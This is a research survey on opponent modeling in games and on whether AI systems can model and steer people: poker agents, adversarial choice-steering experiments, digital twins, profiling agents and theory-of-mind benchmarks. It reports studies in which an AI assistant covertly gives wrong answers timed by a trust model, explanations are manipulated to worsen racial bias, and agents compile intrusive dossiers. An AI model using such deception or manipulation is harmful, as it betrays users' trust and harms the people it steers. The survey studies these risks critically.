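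Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because every throw breaks even on average against uniform play. This means k never rises above 0, so the agent can't safely exploit even an opponent who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row. Suppose the rules add a fourth shape, string, that loses to the other three.

| Round | Budget | Agent's strategy | Opponent's throw | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
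| 1 | 0 | Uniform over the original three | String | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Always paper | Rock | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Uniform over the original three | Rock | 0 |

If the opponent threw string and rock as bait, it has now won back exactly the two points it lost by doing so. The agent then returns to equilibrium play, so a deceptive opponent can't come out ahead on average.

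Of the two Kuhn poker mistakes described earlier, only calling a bet with the jack is a gift. To safely punish an opponent who bluffs too much by betting with every jack, an agent must first win enough from gifts to cover the risk.

The guarantee applies to average results, so an agent can still lose through bad luck. It also requires an exact equilibrium, which researchers don't have for large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore adapted the method to protect the worst-case result of whatever approximate strategy the agent starts with.

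### Recent programs

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a neural network that reads a record of all its earlier hands against the current opponent. It learned by playing copies and past versions of itself, along with simple programs that imitate familiar bad players, such as the "maniac," who nearly always raises, and the "calling station," who always calls. In testing, it played both these programs and new ones.

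The table shows average winnings per hand in Leduc hold'em. The paper labels some figures as chips and others as big blinds, but the two appear to be the same unit.

| Strategy | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem with the record | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

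Against familiar opponents, the exploitation gain is 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, which is 62% of the maximum possible gain. Against new opponents, it is 0.63, or 45% of the maximum. The agent is therefore better at exploiting familiar opponents, though it would look equally good against both groups if judged by raw winnings. Raw winnings don't account for the fact that equilibrium play also wins more from the new opponents, or that more could be won from them.

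Comparing the agent's play with and without the record gives strong evidence that it uses an opponent model, because the network and its training are the same in both cases. Hiding the record could also have hurt the agent's play in other ways, but it still did about as well as an equilibrium strategy without the record.

AlphaExploitem's risk is much less clear. Murgoci and colleagues found that it nearly broke even against an equilibrium player and took this as a sign of robust play, but an equilibrium player does not try to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always throws paper also breaks even against an equilibrium player. The Leduc test opponents all followed fixed strategies too, so none of them could lay a trap.

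The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) checks how much each exploiting strategy could lose before using it. It groups similar situations and looks for actions that the opponent takes much more or less often than an equilibrium player would. Once it is statistically confident of a difference, it builds a cautious model of the opponent using the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes restricted responses, calculates the exact exploitability of each, and rejects any that could lose more than a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand.

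They tested it in Leduc hold'em against 24 programmed opponents, with 800 hands per match. Twelve opponents made one or two blatant mistakes, and the other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium in many places. Gains are in chips per hand near the end of the match, with equilibrium play counted as 0.

| Agent | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for proof of profit, then plays a best response | 0.034 | Not certified |
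| Flips a coin between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The coin flip earned slightly more but risked almost 14 times as much. Li and Huang's agent collected only about 18% of the maximum gain, mainly because it needed more evidence. After 800 hands, it had found something to exploit in only one of the twelve opponents with small, scattered deviations. In longer matches with a more sensitive detector, it found something to exploit in five of them after 2,400 hands and seven after 5,000. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10% can require around a thousand observations of similar situations.

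In another test, the opponent feigned a weakness and then played a best response to whatever the agent did. Li and Huang's agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with its limit on exploitability and 1.25 without it. The larger loss exceeds the average gain available from perfect exploitation in the main test.

Calculating exploitability this way requires examining the whole game, which is practical in Leduc but not in full no-limit poker. Programs for large games look only a few moves ahead and usually assume that the opponent will play well after that. In a variation on an example from *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025), they would miss an opponent who always gives up several moves after hearing a certain phrase. The paper's method also applies the opponent model to the later part of the game, and it more than doubled winnings against opponents who made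 their mistakes there.

Language models are harder to assess. Poker Arena had no equilibrium baseline, so Claude Opus 4.6's winnings could reflect good general play, exploitation or both. Murgoci and colleagues cite 2026 results in which language models could not match specialized poker programs, especially against equilibrium play. The best models did better in GENSTRAT's smaller betting games. GENSTRAT also provides the clearest evidence that language models can exploit an opponent, but that evidence depends on the opponent's strategy being disclosed.

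None of these recent studies tested exploitation on people.

### From cards to people

Exploitation gain has a useful equivalent outside games. Suppose 30% of purchasing managers order machine parts after receiving a standard honest offer, and 36% order when an AI agent tailors its messages to each manager. Modeling the individual managers accounts for at most 6 percentage points of the agent's success rate. A standard offer is not an equilibrium strategy, and a different offer would give a different baseline, but any reasonable baseline is better than attributing all 36% to this modeling.

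The poker results also suggest that learning one person's habits from their choices alone takes a lot of data. A manager might make only a few decisions a month, but she also explains what she wants, answers questions and reacts to suggestions, so an exchange in conversation can reveal more than a bet does. The agent can also use records of other customers as a prior. But a customer who stops replying rarely says why, just as a poker player who folds doesn't show their cards. And if an agent decides that certain customers respond only to pressure and never makes them a plain offer, it won't find out how they would have responded to one.

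Acting on a wrong model carries very different risks in poker and in manipulation. A poker player who misjudges an opponent can lose chips to them, which is why restricted responses are worth computing. A manager who sees through a false claim about low stock can refuse, complain or warn her colleagues, but she usually can't take the seller's money. An established supplier might lose years of orders if caught. A scammer who sends the same claim to thousands of people loses almost nothing when it fails, and can therefore act on a model that would ruin a poker player. Similarly, Johanson and Bowling report that the winners of two poker competitions scored by total winnings had lost to some opponents but took enough from the weakest ones to finish first.

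The guarantees do not carry over to a manager's decision, because exploitability, restricted Nash responses and gift budgets all require a fixed table of payoffs, and nobody has one for her choice. It may depend on her budget, her trust in the supplier and her fear of a shortage. Betting in poker does not change what a chip is worth, but a conversation can change how much each of these things matters to her.

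People can also leave, while the opponents in these experiments had to play every hand. A seller who depends on repeat business therefore has a reason not to exploit a customer. That reason is much weaker when a single decision is large enough to make deception worthwhile even if the customer never returns.

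## Can a model that predicts human choices be used to steer them?

An agent that steers people has to predict how they will react to its own actions, which a poker program that exploits fixed habits does not have to do. Agents have steered real people in laboratory tasks with small payments. In one task, people chose the option an agent was promoting about 70% of the time, although both options carried the same number of rewards. However, two researchers got the same result with a rule based on a hunch about human psychology, so steering does not always require a model fitted to data.

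### An agent trained on simulated people

An agent that learned to steer people by trial and error would need far more practice than volunteers could provide. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore had their agent practice on simulated people.

They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a task. The network predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the outcomes. Training minimized

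−Σ log p

where p is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made, and the sum covers every choice in the data. A prediction of 80% adds 0.22 to the total, 50% adds 0.69 and 20% adds 1.61, so confident mistakes cost the most. Dezfouli and colleagues call this network the learner model. It contains no explicit account of what anyone believes or wants.

They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push the learner model toward a target behavior, and tested it on new people recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the learner model kept track of each person's choices during the session, so the adversary could respond to each person individually. But the learner model's settings came from the whole group in the training data, and it treated two people with the same history as identical.

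In the first task, people made 100 choices between a square on the left and one on the right. After each choice, they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just pay people whenever they chose the target square. But a reward counted toward the 25 even if nobody collected it, so the adversary mostly let people find the target's rewards and assigned the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it.

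The learner model for this task was trained on the choices of 484 people. When 157 new people faced the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model in simulations. The shift from an even split was therefore only about three quarters as large as the model predicted. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. The adversary may also have created reward sequences that were rare in the training data, where the learner model's predictions are least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks, with 3 to 10 units for the human tasks, partly to limit this problem. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent tuned too closely to an imitation of human players, may have had the same problem.

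The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. It received no information about the person and spread the rare shapes through the session, with more toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. The analysis left out anyone with 32 errors or more, to exclude participants who weren't paying attention.

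The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units and sends any number of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any share of the total. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee gets 30, and returning a third of them leaves both players with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It made high repayments at first, especially to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a trustee that repaid at random. Returning nothing at the end takes no insight, since any selfish trustee would do it. The early generosity is more interesting because it cost the adversary money and paid off only if people responded by investing more. But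 random repayment is a weak baseline, and a simple rule such as "repay well for five rounds, then stop" might have earned just as much.

A second adversary used the same kind of learner model to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. With 155 other investors, it left a smaller earnings gap than either the selfish adversary or the random trustee, partly by encouraging people to invest more. Most investors would probably have endorsed the goal of equal earnings.

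### Practicing on the wrong model

Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary for the two-square task that practiced on a different kind of decision maker, an algorithm called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each option pays and updates it after each choice:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

If α is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.5, a reward raises the estimate to 0.6, and no reward on the next try lowers it to 0.48. The algorithm usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. Researchers often model human learning with Q-learning, so an engineer could easily build an adversary on the assumption that people behave this way.

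The table shows how often simulated players chose the target when they faced each adversary.

| Adversary practiced on | Model of humans | Model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model of humans | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The adversary built for humans lost about 80% of its effect, measured from a 50% baseline, when it played against Q-learning, and the one built for Q-learning lost about 66% when it played against humans. The two had learned different tactics. For example, the adversary built for humans exploited their tendency to switch back to the target square after trying the other one and getting no reward.

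This supports the causal version of the precursor idea, that a better model makes attempts at influence more successful, because only the model changed while the task and reward quota stayed the same. The size of the effect is less certain. Nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on real people. The 76.4% figure is also inflated, since the adversary that achieved it trained on the same network that tested it and could have exploited the network's quirks. Against real people, that adversary reached 70%, still well above 58.1%. The comparison is also between a right model and a wrong one, so it doesn't show how much an agent would gain from a slightly more accurate model.

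### The choice engineering competition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to test whether mathematical models could influence choices better than the psychological principles behind "nudges." Researchers could enter a static schedule, which fixed all rewards in advance, or a dynamic program, which could respond to the person's choices. Every entry had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 trials, and the entry in each track that led people to choose the target most often won.

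There are about 6 × 10^46 possible static schedules. An entrant with a model of human choice can have a computer search them for a good one. Without a model, an entrant has to rely on principles such as the power of first impressions, which suggests putting the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end.

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein simulated it with a Q-learning player. The first-impressions schedule, which is based on common sense, got this player to choose the target 55% of the time, and a schedule optimized for Q-learning got 64%. A schedule optimized for CATIE, a different model of human choice, got 53%, so optimizing for the wrong model can work worse than using common sense. The gap was wider with dynamic programs, which got 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one.

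CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration) combines several tendencies, such as repeating earlier choices and following recent trends. When the competition moved from simulated players to real people, the CATIE schedule performed best. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Beyond intuition*, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

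CATIE's margin over the best intuitive schedule was tiny, though. *Behind RaCaS*, a 2025 blog post by a member of a rival team, reports that the team's best static schedule, designed from psychological principles, scored roughly 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. CATIE averaged about 65%, judging by the comparisons in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). The press release and the blog post can both be right if CATIE's significant advantage was over the intuitive schedules as a group.

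The rival team also entered the dynamic track with a program called RaCaS, which got the best result of any entry in either track. While testing schedules on colleagues, the team had heard people say they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people like a pattern they can follow, so RaCaS gave the target option's rewards in a regular sequence and broke off the sequence when someone tried the other option.

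| Approach | Adapts to the person | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological principles | No | about 64% |
| CATIE model | No | about 65% |
| RaCaS, based on a hunch about patterns | Yes | 69.8% |
| Adversary with a learner model (separate study) | Yes | 70% |

The last two rows come from different experiments, so their near tie is only approximate. A fixed schedule that uses no information about the individual accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points between an even split and the 70% figure. Adapting to the person adds about 5. A network fitted to hundreds of people's choices has no visible advantage over a good guess about what people like.

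RaCaS contains an opponent model in the broad sense, since its designers had a theory of how people would react and the program tracked what each person did. But it had no fitted model that could forecast the next choice. A test of predictive accuracy alone would have missed RaCaS, even though it steered people best.

The 262 people who faced RaCaS won an average of about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28. Those who favored the target drew a sensible conclusion from a selected set of facts, since it had produced better rewards in the trials they had seen.

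### Do the best predictors steer best?

A model can predict choices well without being useful for steering them. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but it doesn't show what would make the person switch. A model that is less accurate overall might still capture how people respond to an unexpected reward, which is what steering requires. Dan and colleagues therefore propose competitions like theirs as an alternative to the usual practice of comparing models by how well they fit the data.

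Experiments on teams and on AI explanations provide further evidence on this question, though neither was designed to answer it.

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale et al., 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, every student divided influence points among the three teammates and the assistant, and the team scored the points that had gone to whoever was right. For ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly, with 75% accuracy. Then, without telling the students, the researchers had it try to lower the team's score. If it lied too often, it would lose the influence it needed, so it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to give a wrong answer.

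One version of this model came from psychology. In its simplest form, average trust is

(1 + s × right answers) / (2 + s × right answers + f × wrong answers)

where s and f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. Suppose s is 1, f is 2, and the assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice. Trust is then 9/14, or 64%. Another right answer would raise it to 67%, while a wrong one would lower it to 56%. The other version was a neural network trained on data from the teams.

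The neural network predicted the students' points more accurately than the psychological version did, and the 13 teams facing it also had a larger drop in scores, to significantly below the level of the first ten rounds. Scores also fell for the 12 teams facing the psychological version, but that drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two versions was significant.

Better prediction may not explain all of the extra harm done by the neural network version, because the two versions also had different goals and planned different numbers of rounds ahead. The neural network version aimed for the lowest possible score, while the psychological version aimed for the biggest loss relative to a team without an assistant. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie*, the psychological model was not far behind in accuracy, and the smaller that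 gap is, the less of the extra harm it can explain. Some of the damage probably came from the wrong answers themselves rather than from the use of a trust model, but the study had no assistant that made more mistakes at random for comparison.

### Explanations written for their effect

Many AI systems that advise people explain their recommendations by showing how much each fact counted for or against them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether altering only the explanation could change people's decisions. They kept the recommendation the same and required the altered explanation to support it overall.

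Li and Yin asked participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was politically biased or toxic. For each task, they first trained a small neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people, who each judged 15 cases. They then used the network to find explanations that should push new participants toward a chosen answer.

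In the harmful version, the chosen answer depended on group membership. For example, the explanations pushed people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often people wrongly predicted reoffending. The gap in wrong "yes" answers grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in wrong "no" answers grew in the political bias task. Across two measures in each of four tasks, three of the eight effects were clear and one, for toxicity, was marginal. Li and Yin conclude that manipulated explanations easily influence people, but these results support a somewhat weaker claim.

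In the helpful version, the chosen answer came from a method that combines human and AI judgments and is usually more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where they were already right more than 80% of the time.

Even the helpful explanations were deceptive in one respect. They looked like an account of the reasoning behind the AI system's recommendations, but they were there to influence the reader. Li and Yin produced them without access to that system, so they contained no information about how it had reached its answer.

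The human model's accuracy had no obvious connection to its influence. It was least accurate on the political bias task, at 65%, yet that task produced one of the three clear harmful effects. Four such different tasks can't settle whether accuracy matters. Li and Yin also did not test slanted explanations made without a model of the reader, which might have worked too. An explanation that exaggerates a defendant's criminal record, for example, would probably make people more likely to predict reoffending even without such a model.

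### How far the results carry

The agents in the two-square task and the trust game set the reward for every choice. A seller has much less control, because the purchasing manager can ask two other suppliers for quotes and the agent can't set their prices. An app that hands out points, likes or discounts is a closer match to those tasks, because it sets the rewards and can test its model on millions of users.

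The stakes were also very small. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the two-square task or each unit earned in the trust game. With so little to lose, participants had little reason to look for a trick. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they also give a manipulator more reason to invest in a good model. No experiment described here varied the stakes to test which effect is larger.

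None of these agents had to persuade anyone in conversation or deal with people who came back the next day. Musaffar and colleagues warn that their predictions worked over short periods and in a game where everyone learned the right answer after each round.

### Whether people notice and resist

People can escape some kinds of exploitation even when nobody warns them. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 194 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program looked for one kind of pattern in the student's throws and played whatever would beat the most likely next throw. The students knew nothing about how their opponent worked.

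The programs differed in how many counts they kept of the student's behavior. The simplest kept three, such as how often the student repeated a throw or switched to the one that would beat it. The next group kept nine, for instance by counting separately after a win, a loss and a tie. The most complex kept 27, which let them find patterns that depended on two earlier events.

| Counts kept | Programs | Result |
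|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Students beat both |
| 9 | 3 | Students beat one and broke even with two |
| 27 | 3 | All three beat the students |

Students worked out how the simple programs were adapting and exploited them in return. Against the two strongest programs, however, only 8 of 46 students broke even or better. Losing players said they had tried as hard as the others, so discouragement probably doesn't explain the difference.

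The programs were also most successful at exploiting the patterns that people had shown most strongly when playing each other in an earlier study, with a correlation of 0.96. People apparently found it hardest to drop their strongest habits. Even so, over 300 rounds, the most successful program won only about 50 more than it lost.

In the trivia experiment, people noticed that something was wrong but reacted too slowly. Students facing the neural network version gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues found that the assistant had already done harm by the time students began to distrust it. The teams also did not learn to rely more on their best player. They saw the correct answer after every round, an advantage people seldom have with real advice.

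People were worse at judging explanations. Li and Yin's participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Nobody asked them directly whether the explanations looked altered, and each person saw only one kind, so a side-by-side comparison might have raised more suspicion. But people outside the laboratory usually have no genuine explanation for comparison either.

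Software might be able to detect steering even if people can't. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer et al., 2026) proposes an audit that fits a very small neural network to records of a person's choices and estimates where their preference would settle if they kept choosing one option without being rewarded. In a two-option task, this resting point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 when an adversary set the rewards. If these are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to choosing the option 44% and 75% of the time. People would normally drift away from an option that was no longer rewarded, but under the adversary they had learned to stay with it. The audit flags users whose resting point falls outside the normal range.

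George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that people's behavior beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. A company could use such predictions to protect vulnerable users or to target them. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, errors in measuring that starting point would be enough to produce a negative correlation. Someone who by chance seemed to dislike an option would tend to seem more favorable toward it the next time, even with no adversary.

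An unusual resting point doesn't prove manipulation either, because people also stay loyal to products they have good reason to like. The audit also needs a baseline of unsteered choices, which may be impossible to get for an app that has tuned its rewards from the start.

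## How well can AI systems infer what a particular person thinks?

The learner models that steered people did not distinguish between people with the same history, and Diplodocus had no information about its individual opponents. Both predicted people in general, which is easier than predicting one named person. In studies of simulated individuals, predictions from a detailed record of someone's answers were better than predictions from age, sex and similar facts by between almost nothing and roughly 10 percentage points. AI systems seem to learn more about a person by looking them up or asking them questions.

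### Forecasting a crowd

GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to personality questions before any of them had responded, according to TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses*. It did not predict which person would give which answer.

Standard accuracy scores can hide this difference. Many studies use a measure that *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes as the closeness of a predicted answer to the real one. A perfect match scores 100%, and the largest possible miss scores 0%. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answers 5 scores 83.3%. Now suppose half the people answer 3 and half answer 5.

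| | Prediction for those who answer 3 | Prediction for those who answer 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 83.3% |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | 83.3% |

Model A doesn't distinguish between people at all, while model B separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers therefore also report a correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will give higher answers than whom.

### Simulated copies of real people

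In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about one real person to answer new questions as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2026) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours, and the twin's prompt included the whole transcript, about 6,500 words.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 64% of them, the normalized score is 0.80. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, the twins scored 0.83 from interviews alone and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. Twins that had only demographic facts scored 0.74, as Kinzinger and Hartmann report. The interview twins therefore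 scored 0.09 higher, or about 7 percentage points of ordinary accuracy if people repeat 80% of their answers. With survey answers as well, the gain would be about 10 points.

The same twins scored 0.80 on a personality test but only 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to what an AI would have to predict to exploit someone.

Peng and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from individual data in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They tested digital twins on 164 measures from 19 studies, using records from a project in which 2,058 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions.

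| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 62.9% |
| None, model's own guess | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Full record | 74.8% |

Random answers score 62.9%, so 74.8% is only 11.9 percentage points better than random. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

The full record helped the twins tell people apart, but the average correlation was only about 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and Huang and colleagues found the same fault in economic games. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. An agent built this way might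 have a purchasing manager's whole order history and still predict what a typical manager of her age and income would do.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different inputs, questions and scoring. Interviews may be more informative than questionnaires. They may also include facts that the General Social Survey asks about, such as a person's religion or work, in which case the twin can take the answer from the interview without inferring it.

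Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are more favorable to twins built from questionnaires. They built twins of 500 people in a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions the models had not seen answered. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, which corresponds to ordering two people correctly about 70% of the time. Predictions kept improving as the twins were given more information about a person, but the gains shrank once they had the most informative three quarters of the available answers. Some of the success may come from overlap within the survey, since a person's answers about their job are very informative about their income. The result still matters commercially, because many companies already hold years of similar data on their customers.

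Ordinary writing has proved less useful than survey answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. Most models gave answers close to the population average or to their own defaults, regardless of who wrote the text. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that a digital twin's answers can be plausible but wrong about the individual, so they can convince a reader who doesn't know the person.

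### Centaur and its critics

Centaur does the same job as the learner models in the last section, but across many more tasks. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made 10 million choices. The training improved the model's predictions for people whose data it had not seen, and for new tasks and subject areas.

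A 2026 follow-up by Binz and colleagues found that training language models to be assistants made their behavior less like people's, across several model families. Describing a person to a chat model did not improve its predictions of that person's choices. Chatbot scores may therefore understate how well a developer could predict a person's choices by training the underlying model on human choices.

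Critics object to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same method could fit data unrelated to minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system could produce the same outputs whether or not it thinks, so matching people's choices cannot show whether Centaur thinks.

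This criticism is strong as a point about psychology, but a manipulator doesn't need a correct theory of the mind. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people without one. The lack of such a theory matters more when a manipulator tries something that was rare in the training data.

### What people leave lying around

An AI agent that can search the internet can look up some facts about a person instead of guessing them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on someone from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, AI agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to compile one was 30 hours.

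Some findings required inference as well as search. The agent worked out one family's street and house number from the name of its email domain, and estimated people's time zones from the timestamps on their computer code. It also compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had thought was "well hidden."

Phones hold information that no public search would find. Sarah Radway and colleagues built Priva-See, a system that sends photos, calendars, contacts and location data to a language model and asks it to speculate about sensitive traits. In a study of 465 people, the model often correctly inferred traits such as health conditions and political beliefs, but was sometimes wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026). Occasional errors would matter much more to an employer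 or a police force than to a scammer with thousands of targets.

Most of the information in a dossier is biographical. It might show that a purchasing manager's factory shut down for a week last year, so she probably fears another shortage. It doesn't show whether she believes the seller's claim about stock, which an agent has to infer from what she says in the current conversation.

### A hidden fact

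The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of this task in which some people were trying to mislead. In a game described in its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), one player held a personal fact and was told either to answer honestly or to lie. Humans and AI systems then read 5,060 conversations and guessed the fact.

| Reader | Correct guesses |
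|---|---|
| Humans | 53% |
| Best of 35 released models | about 57% |
| Best fine-tuned open-weight model | 74% |

The meaning of these percentages depends on how many answers were possible. If each fact had two equally likely values, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people would have barely beaten chance and the best released model would have beaten it by about 7 points. With more possible values, all three results would be more impressive. Lying also rules out the easiest strategy, which is to believe every player. If there are two possible values and half the players lie, believing everyone gives the right answer only half the time, and so does believing no one.

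People are so bad at this task that beating them by 4 points is a modest achievement. The fine-tuned models are more worrying. They started as open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, and extra training took them well past all 35 released models. An evaluator who tested only released models would have concluded that AI systems read people slightly better than people do, and missed most of the ability that extra training can produce. But if the training conversations came from the same game, the models may have learned how people lie in that game, and might do worse with a manager haggling over machine parts.

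A reader of a finished transcript also can't ask follow-up questions. AISI has also studied live conversations, where an AI can ask them, using games in which people had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if the partner was an AI. AISI researcher Gausen said in a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets across 16,000 participants.

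A system might win those games with little insight into the other person, by seeming human, putting the person at ease and asking directly. For a manipulator, this approach works as well as inference and avoids much of the uncertainty in the studies of digital twins. A test that has a model make a prediction from a fixed record will therefore underestimate what the same model can find out in conversation.

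### Stories with questions

The usual way to test theory of mind is to tell a story and ask about it. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the question is where she will look first. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble.

Language models have for years been able to answer questions about what a person thinks. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-4 passed classic false-belief tasks, as *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) recounts. In other question-and-answer tests from 2022 and 2023, models sometimes struggled to infer what people know or believe.

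A model can give the right answer about Sally without representing her beliefs. Stories in which someone leaves and an object moves usually end with the person looking in the old place, and a model that has read many of them could learn that pattern. One check is to change a detail that affects her belief, such as having Anne phone Sally to tell her about the move. Most of the words stay the same, but the correct answer becomes the box. Passing many such variations is better evidence that the model represents beliefs, though it can learn common variations too.

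More fundamentally, the question requires only a prediction, so it doesn't test planning theory of mind. For example, someone who wants Sally to look in the box has to find a way to let her know about the move. MindGames, a persuasion task described in the next section, tests this skill by having models try to change what someone does.

Games fall between the two kinds of test, because players have to act on their guesses about each other. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), two partners share four secret keywords, and one gives hints that the other should understand but an eavesdropper should not. A good hint depends on what each listener knows. Language models did worse than a group of non-expert people, although the group was not representative and the models are now old.

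More recent games show a wide gap between stronger and weaker models. In *SocialGym* (2026), nine of ten models failed to identify hidden opponents reliably better than chance in at least one of six games. In one game, Resistance, a leader picks a team and tries to leave out the spies. Random choice puts a spy on the team 79% of the time. The three GPT models did so 43% to 53% of the time, while most open models stayed near chance. In another game, players had to hint that they knew a secret word without revealing it, and five of the ten models gave the word itself as their hint.

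The best results come from tasks that require a model to bring about a belief. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, describes a test in which six models and a group of people worked through 600 such tasks. GPT-5 solved about 80% and was the only model to outperform the people, although its performance varied more than theirs when the context changed. Stronger models have been released since, so current systems can probably solve more than 80%.

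All six models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, and so were people. Prolific considers the models' result mildly reassuring, but people still deceive each other despite showing the same pattern. A manipulator can also manipulate someone by creating true beliefs, as in the plane crash example.

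## Does knowing a person's mind make an AI more persuasive?

In a game designed to reward knowledge of the listener, a language model is far more persuasive when it is given the listener's beliefs and desires than when it has to find them out. But personal information has so far added little in ordinary conversations about politics. Language models already persuade people well by producing many arguments quickly, which requires little insight into the reader.

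### A game that punishes saying too much

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game that tests planning theory of mind, with a computer program as the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) added human listeners.

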